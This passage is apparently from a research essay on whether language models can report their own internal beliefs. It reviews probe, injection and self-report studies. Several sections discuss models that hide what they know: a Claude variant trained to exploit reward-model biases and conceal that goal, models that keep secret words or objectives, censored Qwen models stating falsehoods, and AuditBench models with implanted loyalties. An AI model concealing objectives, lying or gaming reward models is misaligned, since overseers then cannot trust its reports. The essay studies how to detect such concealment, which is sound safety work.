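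But the labels came from a probe trained to detect ethical violations, so a model could succeed by judging the sentences without using any information about its activations. Singh and colleagues assigned the ethical labels to sentences at random, trained a new probe on them, and had the model predict that probe's readings. Accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always choosing the more common label. In another version, with labels not based on ethical judgments, a simple classifier given only the model's initial representation of the words typically did as well as the model.

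The first of these results is weaker than it looks, because a probe trained on random labels finds an arbitrary direction in the activations, which the model may not use. A model could fail to report that direction and still be able to report states it does use, just as Zou and colleagues' models located concepts but not random patterns.

A study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues comes closer to beliefs. They gave models evidence that contradicted something the models had learned, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome. They used the activations to compute how strongly each answer dominated across the layers, and sorted the results into three levels. The model saw 30 labelled examples and had to predict the level for new cases. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the same task but showed it only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no hint that they conflicted.

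| Accuracy in predicting the level | Llama 3 70B, learned answer | Llama 3 70B, new answer | Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | Gemma 3 27B, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common level | 42% | 57% | 42% | 57% |
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier that sees two names | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

The comparison is uneven because the classifier had 450 training examples to the model's 30, but it does show that much of what the models got right can be predicted without access to their activations, perhaps from how common the names are. The models' results are also poor, and in two columns always guessing the most common level would have worked better. The experiment provides little evidence that models have access to how strongly they hold a belief, though it doesn't show that they have none.

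A comparison of this kind depends on how powerful the outside predictor is, since someone who knew a model's weights could in principle compute its activations from the text. Injection avoids this problem because the text is the same whether or not researchers have injected anything.

### Reports that follow the wording

A self-report can also change when nothing relevant to it has changed. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new objection. With each action, the models had to describe their state and rate how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7. They could use a tool that supposedly reset their "processing state" and relieved strain, but it had no effect on the task.

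Over 283 uses of this tool, the rating fell by an average of 1.17 points at the next step. The drop was 0.38 for GPT-5.1, which had given low ratings from the start, and between 1.38 and 1.52 for the others. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a 3. None of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool that only checked the system's status lowered the rating by 0.08 for GPT-5.1 and not at all for Opus, so tool use alone doesn't explain the effect. The description of the reset tool seems to have mattered most. With a plainer message after each use, the drop was 1.29. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even with instructions in the prompt to ignore such language and rate only their progress.

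These ratings are clearly a poor guide to how the task was going. It is less clear that they misdescribed the models' internal states, because Szeider kept the task fixed but not the activations. Szeider accepts that reading about relief might change a state that the rating then describes correctly. A probe could help determine whether this happened.

The same design would work for beliefs. Researchers could change irrelevant wording, check that the probe's reading for p stays the same, and see whether the model's report of p changes. If the report changes, something other than the belief is influencing it.

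### Memory or document

When a document contradicts what a model has learned, the model may follow either its memory or the document. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examined whether models' explanations reflect this choice. It asked eight models, some of them the same system with reasoning turned on or off, 200 questions about famous and obscure subjects. Each model saw a document with a wrong answer, reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

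In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under another. The reasoning behind the two answers was still very similar, with an average score of 0.784 on a scale where 1 is identical, compared with 0.817 when the answers agreed and 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice recalled that Tsutomu Seki was an astronomer who helped discover a comet. In one answer it then entertained the document's claim that he was a politician, and in the other it rejected that claim. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed reliably with its answer.

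Jeripity Venkata concludes that one shouldn't rely on a model's stated argument to learn why it decided as it did. But even honest explanations of opposite answers would share most of their facts. The study also removed phrases that credit a source, such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", before comparing the texts. The comparison therefore can't show whether the models knew which source had determined their answers.

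The confidence ratings were slightly more informative. Among the obscure subjects, a model's confidence wasn't predicted by how well known the subject was, but it was predicted by whether the model had known the answer before seeing the document, with a correlation of 0.134, or about 2% of the variance. This may be a sign that models have some access to what they know. But the models gave their ratings after writing out their reasoning, so they could have based the ratings on what they had just written, which would violate internality. A correlation this weak is also almost no evidence about any single belief.

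### Reports that share a cause with choices

Some fine-tuned models do much better. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, researchers trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, for instance which of two washing machines Gregor Samsa would prefer. Each character valued an item as

U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

where each x is an attribute such as noise or price, scaled from 0 to 1, and the weights p are random. The training examples contained only choices and never mentioned the weights. In a separate conversation, the model had to state the weights as numbers. The researchers also worked out which weights best fitted its choices, and correlated the two.

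| Qwen3 32B | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Match between its choices and the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Match between its stated weights and its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 training steps, the weights guided the model's choices, but its reports barely reflected them. An unconscious belief in a language model would look roughly like this, and someone who had tested only this version might have concluded that the model couldn't access the weights. Further training on choices alone made the reports accurate. The model was also asked only for numbers, and a different kind of question might have elicited accurate reports earlier.

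The difference seems to depend on where a model stores the trained preferences. When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later version was affected five or six layers earlier than the first. The smaller Qwen3 14B, which has 40 layers, had not learned to report accurately. Its reports were much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they also trained later ones. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the layers that produce reports to use it. If they are right, a belief can guide behaviour even though it is stored too late for the model to report it.

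To test whether accurate reports share a cause with the choices, the researchers trained two small add-ons for each of 32 new characters, one for the early version of the 32B model and one for the late version. They estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two profiles. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38, while in the others, choosing relied most on layer 49.

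This is good evidence that the accurate reports were grounded. It is less clear how well the measure would work elsewhere, because all the accurate reporters were built on the late version and all the inaccurate ones on the early version. The 32 pairs therefore mostly repeat one comparison between two versions of a model. The reports are also about what Gregor Samsa wants, so they are more like answers about the world than descriptions of the model's own state. The result is therefore more relevant to a question such as "Who makes the B58?" than to "What do you believe?"

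The formula for r assumes that a model that doesn't use a state when reporting on it will answer as if the state were absent. This assumption may not always hold. Qwen3 4B and 8B learned to choose well, but their stated weights ended up negatively correlated with their choices. Their reports therefore depended on their training in some way, but in the wrong direction.

### Training models to explain their own activations

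Researchers can also train models directly to describe their own internals. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, researchers took features from the activations of a target model, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, and trained several models to describe what activates each feature, for example "city names". They inserted the feature into the explaining model as if it were a word in the prompt, and used descriptions from existing interpretability tools as the correct answers.

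The table gives each model two scores out of 100. One measures how well the model explained features it hadn't seen in training, as judged by a language model. The other measures how well its explanations of whole activations predicted when those activations would occur.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
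| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its activations with the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Reusing the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger Llama did. The researchers found the same pattern for two other kinds of explanation and attribute it partly to privileged access. But two close relatives of the target did about as well on new features, and aligning the activations of the 70B model removed much of its disadvantage. The results therefore suggest that the advantage comes from encoding information in a similar way, which a different model can also do. Singh and colleagues similarly object that a model naturally works best with its own kind of activations.

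The method also differs from an ordinary self-report. The explaining model receives an activation as part of its input, so it doesn't have to detect its own state. Training also changes only the explainer, not the target. Given an activation from Gemma's answer about the B58, such an explainer might output "Volvo Buses". That would be useful, but the explainer would be working like a probe that produces sentences, and its output wouldn't show that Gemma could have reported the belief.

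### Access revealed or created

If a model reports p only after training, it may have had access to p all along, or the training may have created that access. A wine course raises the same problem, since it can teach people names for differences they could already taste or teach them to taste new ones.

The strongest evidence that a model already has access to its own states comes from changes too simple to supply the answer. In an experiment from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, discussed by Singh and colleagues, researchers added one fixed, learned pattern to Gemma 3 27B's activations. This improved its detection of injected concepts by about 75%, including concepts the researchers hadn't used to find the pattern. Because the pattern is the same in every trial, it can't contain information about whether a particular trial includes an injection. That information must already have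 been in the model, and the pattern made the model more likely to use it.

Other cases are more doubtful. Singh and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa trained Qwen 2.5 32B to detect injections, and that it reached 95.5% with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues object to relying on such training because it may install a new mechanism for one task. The untrained Llama in the table scored 43.3 on whole activations, compared with 49.7 after training, so it could already do much of that task. (The researchers picked the best of five attempts for the untrained model, which raises its score.) Training made a much bigger difference on new features. With the fictitious characters, training seems to have given the model access to the weights by changing where it stored them, even though nobody trained it to report them.

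Whether p is inaccessible depends on whether the original model could have reported it. The model's ability to report p after training doesn't settle this, because a probe had already shown that the information was in its activations. The result is more informative if researchers keep the training small and train the model only on unrelated beliefs. They can also check whether a different model learns to report p from the same activations. If it does just as well, the training probably taught the original model to read activations rather than uncovering self-knowledge.

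### From planted states to natural ones

An injected concept differs from a natural belief in ways that could bias the estimated rate in either direction. An injection is strong, sudden and out of place, which may make it easier to detect. A natural belief that fits its context might go unnoticed much more often. But models never encounter injections in training, and strong ones can make a model's output incoherent, while a belief learned in the usual way may be stored where the model's reporting process can easily use it.

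Researchers also usually plant a single concept, such as "bread", and a model that can report a concept may not be able to report a whole belief, such as "Volvo Buses makes the B58". Lindsey lists injecting representations of whole statements as a question for future work.

Lindsey's experiment with inserted answers such as "bread" is somewhat closer to normal use, because nobody had told Claude about injections. Claude was more likely to claim the word as its own if the concept was injected before the answer, but not if it was injected only afterward, so the model seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say the word. In Opus 4.1, this effect was strongest for injections just over halfway through the layers, while the model detected injected thoughts best about two-thirds of the way through. If different mechanisms support different reports, how often one kind of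 report draws on internal states may not be a guide to how often another does.

Fine-tuning on random facts would be a better way to plant a belief, because the model would acquire it much as it acquires other beliefs, and nobody could guess its content. The tests with fictitious characters come close to this, but their results changed from 0.25 to 0.83 during a single training run. Researchers would therefore need to match the planted belief to the natural one in how thoroughly the model has learned it and which layers store it.

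Researchers could also skip planting and collect natural beliefs that a model has already reported in answer to some other question, then count how often it also reports them in answer to the question they care about. Because these beliefs are known to be accessible, the result estimates r itself, not r multiplied by the share of accessible states. This estimate may still be too high for a silent belief, since beliefs that a model has already reported are probably among the easiest to report.

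## Reaching a verdict on a silent belief

Even a good estimate of how often a model reports the beliefs it can access doesn't explain why it is silent about a particular one. The model may not have the belief, the question may have missed it, or training may have given the model a reason to hide it. Researchers can check for each possibility, but the order matters because some checks mean little until others have succeeded.

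### Six checks

Suppose a probe reads a model as taking p to be true, and the model has failed to state p when someone asked.

1. Does the model use the state? Researchers change the state and see whether the behaviour that p ought to guide changes too. If it doesn't, they have no evidence of a belief, and the silence needs no explanation.
2. Was the question about that very information? A model may act on something simpler than what the researchers have in mind, which is the concern behind Shanks and St. John's information criterion. If so, they should ask about the simpler thing.
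3. Have researchers asked in several ways? "Is p true?" and "Do you believe p?" are direct questions. Indirect ones might have the model choose between options, complete a sentence or give advice that depends on p. The same questions should also go to a model that lacks the state, to find out how often p turns up by guesswork.
4. Does the model have a reason to withhold p? The reason may be an instruction in the prompt, a penalty during training, or something the model would lose by telling. If there is one, researchers should ask again with the pressure removed.
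5. Does the model report comparable states that researchers know are present? This is where the consultation rate comes in. The comparison states should resemble p in content and in how thoroughly the model has learned them.
6. Does changing the state change any answer? If it does, the state reaches the process that produces the answers, even if none of them states p, and a better question might bring p out.

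An evaluator has to look for a reason the model might withhold a state before comparing its silence with its reports of other states. A model that developers have trained to deny having feelings might still report ordinary facts almost perfectly. That contrast would make its silence about feelings look like a lack of access, even though training explains it.

Varied questions can reveal a lot on their own. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an automated investigator that looked for hidden behaviours in 56 models. Its most effective tools had other models write diverse prompts for the model under investigation, and didn't need access to that model's activations. Tools that examined activations also helped sometimes.

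### Five verdicts

| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| No belief found | The probe fails its controls, or changing the state has no effect on the behaviour that p should guide |
| Accessible but not elicited | The model uses the state and has no evident reason to withhold p; some suitable question gets it to report p more often than a model without the state would |
| Withheld | The model uses the state, has a reason not to report it, and shows signs of drawing on it while silent |
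| Undecided because the reporting process is unproven | The model uses the state and no question has brought out p, but nobody has shown that the model reports comparable states |
| Inaccessible relative to a stated set of questions | The model uses the state, reports comparable states and has no evident reason to withhold p; every question in the set fails, and changing the state changes none of the answers |

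Claude's belief about the line width was accessible but not elicited, since the model gave the right number when asked. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition belongs under "no belief found", because the features researchers traced represented numbers and sums, and none represented the method.

The Volvo case can't be placed in the table yet, because a probe's ranking of answers doesn't show that Gemma uses the information. The partly trained Qwen model comes closer to the last verdict, because its choices followed weights that it reported badly. But the model was asked for those weights only as numbers, so the evidence supports only "undecided".

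### Telling withholding from a lack of access

From the outside, a model that withholds p looks the same as one that can't access it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) presents three kinds of model built to study this. One kind holds a secret word such as "gold", another follows a coded instruction in the prompt, and the third knows the user's gender. All of them conceal what they know when asked directly. The models in *AuditBench* don't admit to their implanted behaviours either, which include secret political loyalties and deferring too much to users. Someone who didn't know how these models were made could easily conclude that their knowledge was unconscious.

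The obvious test is to remove the pressure without supplying the answer. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2025) trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. The training did not involve hidden objectives. The study then gave the models tasks with a secret second objective and questioned them about it. Questioning detected these objectives with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 is high only if questioning catches most hidden objectives and raises few false alarms. The original model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. The trained models also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of their objectives.

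This is strong evidence of withholding, because practice in admitting mistakes about, say, geography can't teach a model what its secret objective is. But this is an easy case, because Li's models had received their objectives as instructions, so the information was in their input. A belief acquired in training might be harder to bring out.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that Chinese developers had trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects, rather than models trained to withhold information for an experiment. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers chose 90 questions on twelve such subjects and used an uncensored model's answers to compile more than 1,500 facts that a good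 answer might mention.

Several methods made two Qwen3 models more truthful:

- leaving out the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, so that the model simply continues a text
- adding 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions to the prompt
- training the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with the censored subjects

None of these supplies facts about Tiananmen, so the additional true statements must have come from the model. The censored models could also classify their own answers as true or false almost as well as an uncensored model. But no method removed all the falsehoods.

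The text that worked best for the larger model presented a "Chinese AI" that gives the official line and then an "Unbiased AI" that the model had to speak for. Someone could object that the model was playing a part rather than saying what it believed, though this objection is weaker for the other two methods. A more important limitation is that the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. They knew from the start that much of the information was accessible, so the results don't show how well these methods would work on a belief that a model has never stated.

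A model's reason to withhold p also doesn't prove that it is withholding p, since it may be giving a stock denial. Removing the pressure could lead the model to report p in either case, so the new report shows that p was accessible but not why the model was silent. Determining why requires evidence from the time of the silence.

### A model with a hidden objective

Reward models score a language model's replies during training. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude to exploit them. Its training data included fictional research on biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to act on some of these biases, while penalising it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on biases it had not been trained to act on. For instance, it added a rhyming verse about the poem to the poems it wrote.

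An objective is not a belief, so p has to be stated separately. Here, p is the claim that reward models give higher scores to replies with certain features.

Lindsey and colleagues examined this model with a stand-in network of the kind they used for addition. They trained the network on ordinary text and the fictional research, but not on any conversations. One of its features was active almost only in passages about the research. Yet when they presented 100 short questions or statements as conversations between a human and an assistant, the feature was active in all 100. Without the conversational format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem, and one of the biases concerns poems. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the plain versions.

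So the model represented these biases whenever it spoke as the assistant, even if they had nothing to do with the subject. For the same reason, the feature's activity doesn't show that it influenced any particular reply. To find that out, the researchers suppressed the features:

| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Before | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
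| Advising the user to call 911 after a list of law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after the same list | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Naming the best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The model clearly uses the state, though less in the last case than in the others. Most of the support for "chocolate" came from features for recipes and herbs, which did not depend on the features for reward models. Training had apparently created a direct habit of recommending chocolate. If the model explained its choices without mentioning reward models, it would omit a minor cause of the soup but a major cause of the verse.

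Anthropic writes that the model was "reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly", so the question was about roughly the right thing. Marks and colleagues also had the model write the user's side of a conversation, which Casademunt and colleagues list among the techniques that have been very successful at bringing out secret knowledge. A penalty on what the assistant says may have little effect on what the model writes as the user.

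With a known penalty, silence is almost no evidence of a lack of access. Suppose the model would consult p nine times in ten if it could access it (r = 0.9), would then withhold it nine times in ten (c = 0.9), and would never come up with p by guesswork. If p is accessible, the probability of silence is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91

and if p is inaccessible, the probability is 1. Silence then moves the probability that p is inaccessible from 50% to 52%.

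*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines the same model with the J-lens at the start of its replies, checking whether "reward" and "bias" are among the 25 highest-ranked words. Both words appeared for neutral questions such as 17 times 23, for requests such as a banana bread recipe, and for questions about the model itself, such as "Tell me about yourself". Neither appeared for any prompt in a version of the model without the hidden objective. So when the model spoke about itself, some of the relevant information was already in the part of its activations that its reports mainly draw on.

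The verdict is that the model withheld the information, but the evidence that it had access to the information is stronger than the evidence that it deliberately concealed it. The words "reward" and "bias" were present whatever the prompt, so their presence doesn't show that the model consulted them when deciding what to say about its goals. It may have learned a stock description of itself that it recites without drawing on those words, even while they are active. Training an otherwise identical model without the penalty would help test whether the penalty caused the silence. It probably did if that model talks freely about reward models, but something else must explain the silence if that model is just as reticent.

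### Whether models secretly believe they are sentient

Researchers knew what the hidden-objective model believed and why it was silent, but when a chatbot denies being sentient, they know only that developers may have trained it to. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested whether such denials conceal a belief that the model is sentient. They define sentience roughly as consciousness together with experiences that feel good or bad. They studied eight open models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters.

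The main questions were 51 like "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" Each also had a version about humans and one about language models in general, and each version had a negated form. Other questions were about emotions and the senses. The models had to answer yes or no.

Kaiser and Enderby then trained three classifiers on the models' activations at the end of each question, before the answer. The simplest, logistic regression, is an ordinary linear probe that gives the probability that the true answer is yes. The second classifier, called mass-mean, first computes

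θ = μ(yes) − μ(no)

the difference between the average activations for questions whose true answer is yes and those whose true answer is no. It then bases its prediction only on how far an activation lies along θ. The third also takes into account whether the question contains a negation.

The training questions had known answers, such as that humans can get bruises and that language models can't secrete digital pheromones. A model usually answers such questions correctly, so a classifier could succeed by predicting what the model is about to say. Such a classifier would be useless for finding a concealed belief. Kaiser and Enderby took two precautions against this.

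They added 100 questions that models have been under pressure to answer falsely, such as whether they know how to assemble firearms from parts, and assumed that the true answer was yes. They also repeated the training questions with an instruction always to answer "Yes" or always to answer "No", which separates the answer from the truth. (They discarded questions on which a model gave the correct answer a probability below one half. If they applied this rule to the firearms questions too, it would have removed the very denials that those questions were meant to provide, and their description leaves this open.)

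For Qwen3 32B without written reasoning, the average probabilities of "yes" were:

| | Humans | Language models | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it true that … conscious?": answer | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| The same: logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| "Is it true that … not conscious?": answer | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| The same: logistic regression | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

The model answered that humans are sentient and that it is not, and the classifier's outputs mostly matched its answers. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-OSS 20B.

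The last row shows the weakest agreement, with an average of 0.65. This classifier tends to give values near 0 or 1, so it must have marked a fair number of the negated statements as false. The models' written reasoning suggests that they misread the negated wording, although the scores alone might suggest some belief in sentience. In one example, Qwen reasoned that it had no subjective experience, then answered no when asked whether it was *not* aware of its own existence, probably because it had lost track of the negation.

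### What the forced answers showed

The forced answers tested whether the classifiers were detecting anything besides the upcoming reply. When instructed to say "Yes", Qwen affirmed its own sentience almost every time. Logistic regression's output stayed below 0.25, but mass-mean's rose from about 0.15 to 0.79, so mass-mean was largely following the answer, as was the third classifier. On the negated questions, the latter two classifiers had averaged below one half for the model itself even without a forced answer, which could have been evidence of a secret belief. Kaiser and Enderby discount this result because both classifiers proved unreliable.

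A classifier that never contradicts a model would also find no secret beliefs, so Kaiser and Enderby needed a case in which a denial was probably false. They used another 100 questions about knowledge of cybersecurity, fraud and social engineering. When Qwen denied having such knowledge, logistic regression gave values close to one, even in the clearest cases, where Qwen said that language models have the knowledge but that it doesn't.

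This control is valuable, but the classifiers had trained on questions about forbidden knowledge to which the right answer was always yes, at least before negation. They could have learned to answer yes to questions on illicit subjects without detecting any belief. A classifier trained only on general facts, such as which country a city is in, couldn't have learned this shortcut. It gave much the same result on sentience, 0.06 for the model itself, but the study reports the test on fraud and cybersecurity only for the classifiers trained on forbidden knowledge.

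Some apparent beliefs disappeared when the researchers checked how the model had interpreted the question. GPT-OSS 20B gave an average probability of 0.56 to having senses such as hearing and touch, but only 0.04 when the same questions were about language models. In its reasoning, it had often taken "you" to mean the user or people in general. When asked whether it could feel someone touching it, the model noted that humans have a sense of touch and answered yes. The classifier's reading matched that answer, as it should have if the model was answering a question about humans, so neither was evidence of what the model believed about itself.

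### What Kaiser and Enderby can conclude

The verdict for these models is "no belief found", because the classifier most likely to detect a concealed belief in sentience gave no reliable sign of one. This result therefore gives no grounds for saying that the models are withholding such a belief or lack access to it. The belief could still exist, since a model could store it in a form that a classifier trained on examples involving bruises and pheromones doesn't detect.

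Kaiser and Enderby consider whether their classifiers detect beliefs by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. They think the standard of use seems to be met, partly because logistic regression stayed stable under forced answers. This stability shows that the classifier's reading differs from the model's answer, but it would take an intervention to show that the model relies on what the classifier reads.

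Cameron Berg and colleagues did intervene, and their result seems to support the opposite conclusion. When they suppressed features related to deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B, the model became more likely to claim consciousness. One reading is that its usual denials are lies. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that suppressing the features may instead change what the model believes. They propose future work that reads a truth classifier while altering those features, which could help decide between the two explanations.

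Berg and colleagues also found that models claim to have experiences more often when told to focus on their own processing. Kaiser and Enderby tried a similar prompt on Qwen, and the average probability of "yes" for the model itself rose to 0.31. The classifier's reading was only 0.05, so if either answer was insincere, it was the claim to be sentient. But the probability for humans fell to 0.68, which suggests that the prompt had confused the model in general.

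The study doesn't show that the models lack sentience, and Kaiser and Enderby don't claim that it does. They point out that a model can be truthful, in the sense of not lying, and still be wrong about itself, as people often are. The reasoning they print suggests how this could happen. Qwen argued that it has no inner world because most experts agree that current AI systems are not conscious. That argument is about AI systems in general, and anyone could make it without examining Qwen. A denial based on it may express a real belief without telling us anything about the model's own states.

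Other models, or the same ones in longer conversations, might give different results. Kaiser and Enderby asked their questions without any lead-up, and they suggest letting a model explore the subject over several turns before asking. Qwen's probability of affirming its own sentience also fell with model size, from about 0.59 in the smallest version to 0.05 in the largest. The smallest Llama model gave a probability of only 0.30 that humans are conscious, so it probably didn't understand the questions.

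### What more questions can't prove

No number of failed questions proves that a model can't report p. They can at most put a limit on how many questions of the same kind would succeed. If a share q of all questions of some kind would bring out p, the probability that n randomly chosen ones all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

q ≈ 3/n

so after 100 failures, researchers can be fairly confident that no more than about 3% of such questions would work. The limit doesn't apply to questions of any other kind. A thousand requests to continue a passage would never have produced Claude's line width, while one request for the number did.

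This is why the last verdict in the table specifies a set of questions. Researchers can test the claim "inaccessible to yes-or-no questions in English, answered without written reasoning" and refute it by finding an exception. They can also use it to decide which questions to try next.

Each verdict applies to a particular state rather than to the model as a whole, because a model may both withhold and confabulate. If the hidden-objective model were asked why it put chocolate in the soup and replied that chocolate adds depth to the flavour, it would be keeping quiet about reward models while making up a reason. Getting it to stop withholding would not necessarily make its explanations accurate.

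*Introspection Adapters* (2026) provides evidence of this problem. An introspection adapter is a small set of additional weights that improves a model's ability to describe behaviours it has learned. The study suggests that the adapters bring out an ability the models already had. But with an adapter, models that lacked the behaviours used in its training tended to report those behaviours anyway, and the original model, which had no implanted behaviours, did so especially often. A report obtained this way may be true, or it may be an invention that training has made more likely. To tell which, researchers have to test the same adapter on a model that lacks the reported behaviour.
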